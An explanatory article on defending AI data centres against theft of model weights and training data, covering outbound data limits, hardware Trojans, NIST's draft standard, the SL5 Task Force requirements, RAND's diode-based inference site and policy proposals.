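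Legitimate exceptions may be a more common weakness. A developer that trains one model at several sites has to move enormous amounts of data between them, and each link is an opening that the limit doesn't cover. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce both the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them.

### Why training data gets less protection

At 1 megabit per second, a thief can send out 10.8 gigabytes in a day. That is about 1 per cent of a terabyte of weights, which is nearly worthless on its own. If a patient's record takes up 10 kilobytes of text, the same amount of data holds the records of about a million people. A thief caught on the second day would therefore have stolen a hospital's archive but not a usable model.

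The thief can also search the dataset first and take the drug trials but not the scraped web pages. Training data therefore depends much more on encryption, restricting which machines can read it, and keeping altered equipment out, so Apple's approach suits it better than Anthropic's.

ASL-3 focuses on model weights. Anthropic says its wider security programme also covers customer data and other intellectual property, but its 2025 report describes no comparable limit on outbound transfers of either.

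### What the companies disclose

Apple has published by far the most detailed account of how it checks hardware. Anthropic's report says the company buys from a restricted list of vetted vendors but doesn't describe how anyone inspects the servers and accelerators that run its models. The report's examples of supply-chain attacks involve software libraries, development tools and cloud providers. Google and Microsoft support Caliptra, an open root of trust that covers the firmware a chip runs, not parts that someone might have added to the board.

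Anthropic's report also gives no figure for the outbound limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Keeping the figure secret makes sense, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it. An independent auditor could confirm that the limit exists, covers every site and is low enough, without publishing the number. IAPS has called for a security standard for AI data centres, partly so that companies can credibly show customers and insurers how well protected they are.

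## Data centre designs that do not trust every component

Apple and Anthropic each protect an existing service against part of the threat from compromised hardware. A purpose-built data centre could go further. Its designers would assume that some equipment is compromised and arrange the rest so that the compromised equipment either can't read the weights or can't send them out.

Three documents from 2026 move towards such a design. A draft from the US standards agency NIST describes the threats and makes general recommendations. A standard from the SL5 Task Force sets requirements that developers would have to start working on years in advance. RAND goes furthest, with a design for a site that uses one-way links and runs only finished models.

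### NIST's draft

NIST published the draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took public comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the draft implements the Trump administration's call for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson write that such data centres still lack their own established security standards, and they intend the draft as groundwork for future guidelines. Private companies can choose whether to follow the draft.

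Guo and Tomlinson count states among the attackers who try to install backdoors in servers, accelerators and network equipment. They say the danger comes partly from demand for AI hardware, which has shortened development cycles and left production concentrated in a poorly secured supply chain. But their draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the supply chain, building, cooling and power systems, and staff to a related project, so it has no rules for choosing a supplier or inspecting a server on arrival.

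The draft's recommendations are mostly about access and oversight. Operators should guard the gateway that receives users' requests, log what goes in and out, and require a person to approve critical actions such as deploying a new model. They should also adopt "zero trust", which means checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program on every request. This would limit what an attacker could do with a compromised router or management controller (BMC), but it wouldn't help against a compromised accelerator, which has a genuine identity and a legitimate reason to receive the weights. For attacks on hardware and firmware, the draft recommends roots of trust and confidential computing, neither of which can reveal a malicious circuit.

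Guo and Tomlinson also observe that hardware in these very dense data centres fails daily, and sometimes hourly. They treat this as a reliability problem, but it also raises the risk of theft, because someone could intercept a replacement part on its way to the site and tamper with it. If one part failed every hour and each failure needed a replacement, a site would install nearly 9,000 new parts a year. Operators therefore need to inspect every replacement part, as well as inspecting every server before the site opens.

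### A network with no outside connection

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out how AI developers could reach SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first requirements. By 2028 or 2029, developers should be able to activate SL5 protection within six months of deciding to do so. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also from the SL5 Task Force, gives the range as three to six months. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, but that doesn't mean that they or their companies endorse it.

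Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. It is mainly intended for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where a model is worth more for internal work than for serving customers. The central requirement is that the developer's secure network has no connection to any outside network, which is more reasonable when the model is mainly valuable for internal work.

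That network contains "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and do all the work that needs direct access to them. They run only programs that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave it. The cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a value for the cap, but a developer could calculate one from the size of the model and the time a theft should take. Stealing a terabyte would take five years at about 51 kilobits per second, slightly slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. That rate allows about 550 megabytes a day, enough to send ten pages of text daily to each of some 18,000 people. If a thief could compress the weights to 144 gigabytes, the cap would have to fall to about 7 kilobits per second to keep the theft at five years, which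 is enough for 2,600 people. Those limits might suit a large laboratory's researchers, but they are too low for a public chatbot.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to use less of the allowance. A model could send out its answer without its reasoning, or send only the plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out. They acknowledge that the whole idea assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs a developer needs.

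Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect to each other by network. If they need to exchange more data than the cap allows, somebody has to carry it on encrypted drives. Delivering ten terabytes once a day averages about 0.9 gigabits per second, but the data arrives up to a day late. Developers who train one model across several sites exchange updates far more often than once a day, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules.

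Altered firmware in a self-encrypting drive could expose both the data and the key, so the enclave would have to encrypt the data before writing it to the drive. It should also keep the key away from the accelerators, because a key is small enough to leak out under even a very strict cap on outgoing data, and a thief who had copied the drive in transit could then decrypt the copy.

### Buying hardware for SL5

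The procurement rules cover the whole supply chain. A developer has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and extend its security terms to their subcontractors. It has to screen key people who develop critical components, and inspect critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. If no supplier of a component is trustworthy enough, the developer may have to develop that component itself.

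For most of these rules, Thiergart and colleagues refer the reader to an existing NIST guide on supply chains. They don't specify how many chips to destroy for inspection or how closely to examine them, but they require developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the server can't read the chip's protected memory, that the chip's attestation is valid and that it rejects unsigned firmware. A chip with a hardware Trojan could still pass all of them. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other mechanism. Their remedy is for chip makers to use anti-tamper techniques throughout design and production, which doesn't protect against a dishonest chip maker.

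The rules for encryption equipment are stronger. Links between buildings on the wider secure network must pass through at least two encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an attacker has compromised any given encryptor, and that the chances are independent. Then

probability that both are compromised = 0.05² = 0.25 per cent

The standard counts the two devices as different if different companies made them, but they might still contain the same chip. A developer should therefore compare the devices' components as well as their manufacturers.

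Buying accelerators from two suppliers increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one compromised accelerator to start reading weights. With encryptors from two suppliers, by contrast, a thief has to defeat both to read the traffic. If a developer runs the same model on two makes of accelerator, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one can leak weights rises to almost 10 per cent. A second supplier does protect the developer against shortages and sabotage.

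The enclaves also need shielded racks that weaken radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of 10 billion. Because a radio signal's power in open space falls with the square of the distance, its range shrinks by a factor of 100,000. A thief could receive the signal from the Sorbonne researchers' Trojan 100 metres away, but only about a millimetre outside such a rack. The racks are a convincing defence against hidden radios as long as the doors stay closed and no cable carries the signal through the shield.

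### What accelerators still lack

No accelerator on sale meets the requirements. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the protection of the GPU's memory still depends on the confidential computing features of the server's main processor, which researchers have broken with cheap interposers. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control what the server can read. Encrypted data would go straight into the accelerator, which would decrypt it only after blocking the server's access. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, works this way without trusting the main processor.

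An SL5 accelerator would also have to detect physical attacks on its computing circuits and memory, and perhaps erase its contents when somebody opens the package. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks. The accelerator would also have to encrypt its links to other accelerators, which Nvidia's Blackwell already supports. Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, doubles the data that each GPU's link to the others carries, and VentureBeat describes encryption across the entire rack.

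The hardest requirement is to stop what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small programs, each of which might be signed and harmless on its own. Suppose one program copies a block of memory and another sends finished results to the server. A compromised server could order the accelerator to copy the weights into the results area and then send them out, even if both programs were signed. The accelerator's firmware could block any sequence that the developer hasn't approved, or the developer could merge the steps into larger programs and verify that these leak nothing in any combination. The second approach doesn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it would mean more work every time researchers changed the model. Neither is yet known to be practical for training.

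These features have to be in the design before the maker sends it to the factory, so buyers can't have them added once a chip is on sale. Developing them takes years. A feature that no chip maker has started on by the end of 2026 will probably miss the 2028 target and may miss 2029 too.

### RAND's site for finished models

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes one that its researchers think developers could build today with proven technology. The difference is that this site only runs models that a developer has already trained, on fixed software, with very limited connections and restricted physical access. Developers cannot yet order a finished site, and RAND recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

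RAND's design divides the site into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. A typical optical diode has a light source on one side of a fibre and only a detector on the other. No software can send anything back, because the receiving side has no light source. An ordinary optical module contains both a laser and a detector, so a buyer needs to check that the receiving side has only a detector, which is far easier than checking a processor for a Trojan.

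A model has to send answers back, so it needs a link in each direction. *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024), a patent application, describes an arrangement in which one diode carries data into a high-security area and another carries data out. Everything that leaves has to use the outbound link, where the operator can inspect it and fix the maximum speed. On an ordinary two-way connection, even a file transfer into the site produces a stream of outgoing acknowledgements, and a compromised machine could hide data in them.

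### Following a request

A site based on these principles might handle a question as follows. The user's device encrypts the question and sends it over the internet to an outer gateway, which passes it through the inbound diode. A small checking device inside decrypts the question, confirms that it is plain text of a permitted length and forwards it to the servers, whose accelerators produce an answer. A second device checks the answer's length and format, encrypts it for the user and sends it through the outbound diode at a fixed time. The table shows what an attacker could do with a compromised part at each point.

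| Compromised part | What it could read | What it could send out |
|---|---|---|
| Internet routers, optical modules and outer gateway | Encrypted questions and answers, and when they pass | Nothing from inside, apart from answers the site releases |
| Inbound diode | Encrypted questions | Nothing, if the inner side has no light source |
| Inbound checker | Readable questions | Nothing directly, though it could pass hostile input to the servers |
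| Server processor, memory, drives and BMC | Readable questions and answers, and any weights that the accelerators don't keep encrypted | Data hidden in answers |
| Accelerator | Its share of the weights, and the questions and answers it processes | Data hidden in answers |
| Outbound checker and encryptor | Readable answers, and anything else the servers pass to it | Anything it receives, disguised as encrypted answers, up to the speed of the link |
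| Outbound diode | Encrypted answers | Only the encrypted answers it already carries |

The BMC is much less useful to a thief here than in an ordinary data centre, because administrators would have to work inside the site and the management network would have no route out. Apart from the accelerators, the most sensitive component is the outbound encryptor, because encrypted text looks like random data and nobody outside could tell an encrypted answer from encrypted weights. A thief who compromised the encryptor would also have to compromise a server or accelerator, since the encryptor never receives the weights in normal use.

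An accelerator can always hide some data in the wording of its answers, but the volume of answers limits how much. Suppose the site answers 10,000 questions a day at 2 kilobytes each, or 20 megabytes in total. If a thief could use a tenth of that for stolen data, a terabyte would take about 1,370 years to leak, and the compressed 144-gigabyte file about 200 years. At 10 million questions a day, the compressed file would leak in 72 days. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which have few enough users to keep such leaks slow.

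The thief would also need someone who receives readable answers, such as a dishonest user. But the key that decrypts the stored weights would fit in a single answer, so the operator should destroy the drives that delivered the encrypted model and make sure no other copy encrypted with the same key remains outside.

### What formal verification covers

RAND also relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component follows its specification for every possible input, whereas testing can only try some of them. An attacker who controls the outer gateway could send millions of malformed messages to find one that confuses the inbound checker. A correct proof would show that no such message exists, provided the specification is right.

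Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components. An AI accelerator's driver is much too large and changes too often, which is one reason each part of RAND's design is minimal and built for one purpose.

A proof can also leave out ways of leaking data. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) explains that an operating system can keep two programs from reading each other's memory, but each program's memory use still changes the state of the processor. The other program can detect these changes by timing its own operations. Sison works on closing this channel in seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers have proved its code correct.

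Timing could also carry data out of the site. If a compromised server can choose when an answer leaves, and an observer can distinguish *n* different delays, then

hidden bits per answer = log₂ *n*

A compromised component could leak data by varying the delay before each answer. If it chooses among 1,024 delays, each answer carries 10 bits. At 10,000 answers a day, that is far too slow to steal weights, but 26 answers could leak a 256-bit key. Sending answers at fixed times closes this channel. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that goes further, removing hidden signals from the timing of messages, their headers and the electrical or optical signal itself. The gateway is meant to let an auditor check that a data centre isn't running undisclosed work, but the covert channels it removes are ones a thief could also use.

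MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* assumes that a state has hidden hardware in the servers so well that even a trained inspector wouldn't find it. It argues that defence becomes much cheaper if defenders tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second. Tolerating such leaks is reasonable for weights, but not for encryption keys or patient records.

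A proof covers a component's design, but a factory can still add a Trojan to the chip. RAND's components are easier to inspect for Trojans because they are small. A checker made with an older manufacturing process would be fast enough for short text messages, and an inspector using Puschner and colleagues' method could photograph a sample of the chips in a day or two each, which isn't feasible for a modern accelerator. A sensible design therefore relies as much as possible for its security on parts simple enough to prove correct and photograph, and assumes that the accelerator may be compromised.

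### Can researchers work in such a place?

RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. A model without an internet connection can't look things up or operate a customer's systems, which many people now expect AI agents to do. With fixed software, a known flaw may remain until the operator approves an update. Restricted access slows repairs, and a failed drive or accelerator probably has to be destroyed on site rather than returned to its maker.

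These limits would hamper researchers more than users, because researchers change their code many times a day and often want to examine a model's internal workings directly. Under the SL5 standard, they couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would first need testing and a signature. A developer whose competitors had no such rules would fall behind, which is the main reason to doubt that any company would adopt them voluntarily. RAND describes a similar trade-off in its study of algorithmic insights, where dividing research into separate compartments is central to protecting it, but higher levels of protection place a greater burden on the organisation.

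Thiergart and colleagues try to keep most research out of the enclaves. AI-designed experiments could run on confined machines in the wider secure network without full human review of the code. This would help with much routine work, but training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals need direct access to the weights.

A site that only runs finished models doesn't slow research, because the researchers work elsewhere. But copies of the weights also exist there, and a thief could steal them from the training cluster or a forgotten checkpoint without going near the secure site. RAND's design therefore protects a model properly only if the developer trained it under comparable protection, or if the model became sensitive later and the developer can find and delete every other copy.

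In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the United States create "optionality" by developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them. Developing the tools wouldn't slow anyone's research. This is a good argument for starting work on chips and buildings, which take years. It is less convincing as a plan for protecting weights, because a developer would have to accept the slowdown from using the tools when its models had become most valuable and competition was probably fiercest. Even a six-month changeover to SL5 might be too slow, and it can't recover anything already stolen.

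### The proposed national effort

Nevo doubts that companies will pay for SL5, because they would suffer only part of the harm if a foreign state stole or sabotaged their models, and a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, similarly argue that the government should treat the security of leading laboratories as its own responsibility.

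Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national programme led from the White House. On hardware, the government would share anti-tamper technology it has so far kept to itself and fund research into accelerators that resist physical attacks. The Commerce Department would trace components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with them. IAPS also wants the department to map the supply chain and discourage the use of Chinese components. Nevo suggests lists of trusted suppliers and a strategic reserve of critical parts. The reserve would protect against shortages and give inspectors time to examine parts before a data centre urgently needed them.

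The programme would begin with small secure sites that run models but don't train them, much like RAND's design. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. The NSA and other agencies would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter to test their defences. The NSA is well suited to this because it has intercepted equipment itself and knows better than most how an altered delivery escapes notice.

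Thiergart and colleagues ask for less, but they also doubt that private companies can reach SL5 alone. They worry most about vetting staff, because companies lack the government's legal powers and information. Government cooperation could also give developers access to the NSA's own class of network encryptors and to the Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits chip makers for defence work. It is unclear whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify a building that would normally need government approval.

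US government involvement in such a site would be a drawback for foreign developers. A European or Indian developer renting space there would have much the same reason to distrust that government as China has to distrust Nvidia's chips.

### What developers could do now

Most measures that restrict outbound data need no new chips. The table shows roughly how far each has progressed as of the end of 2026.

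| Measure | Stage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connection | Available | Unsuitable for public services |
| Data diodes and slow outbound links | Available | Small secrets still get out |
| Two encryptors from different makers | Available | They may share a component |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Available, but builders must plan for them | Do not stop data leaving by cable |
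| Encrypted links between accelerators | On sale in the newest generations | The accelerators still read the weights |
| Formally verified checkers | Technology exists; each site needs its own | Proofs may omit timing |
| Accelerators that shut out the server by themselves | Research design | Needs new chips |
| Accelerators that resist physical attack | Not on sale | Needs new chips |
| Proof that an accelerator has no Trojan | No practical method | Inspection takes too long and destroys the chip |

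Some software measures fit between these stages. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a format from the company OPAQUE that is meant to prevent a model from running on unapproved machines. The format's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. Ordinary software stores a model in large continuous blocks of an accelerator's memory and reads them in a predictable order, which helps a thief reassemble the model. *CloakLM* (2026) breaks up and shuffles these blocks. This should hinder someone who can read only the memory, but probably not someone who controls the whole accelerator, because the accelerator needs the correct order to do its calculations.

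The most ambitious hardware proposal is a secure weight module. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes it as a device that stores the weights and does all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant case, accepts only a few commands, and runs none of a server's general-purpose software. A thief could then no longer use the server's processor, memory or BMC to steal the weights. The buyer would still have to trust whoever made the module, and the entire model would be concentrated in one product. A developer would be wise to put the module behind a slow outbound link as well.

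Developers are still far from any of this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups but not states. The report was based on a Financial Times story with two unnamed sources. If it is right, a foreign intelligence service can probably steal the weights without tampering with any hardware. Strict limits on outbound traffic and isolated networks are the best place to start, because they work against ordinary hacking as well as altered equipment. Developers have to start ordering better accelerators at the same time, or the chips won't be ready when they have closed the easier routes.
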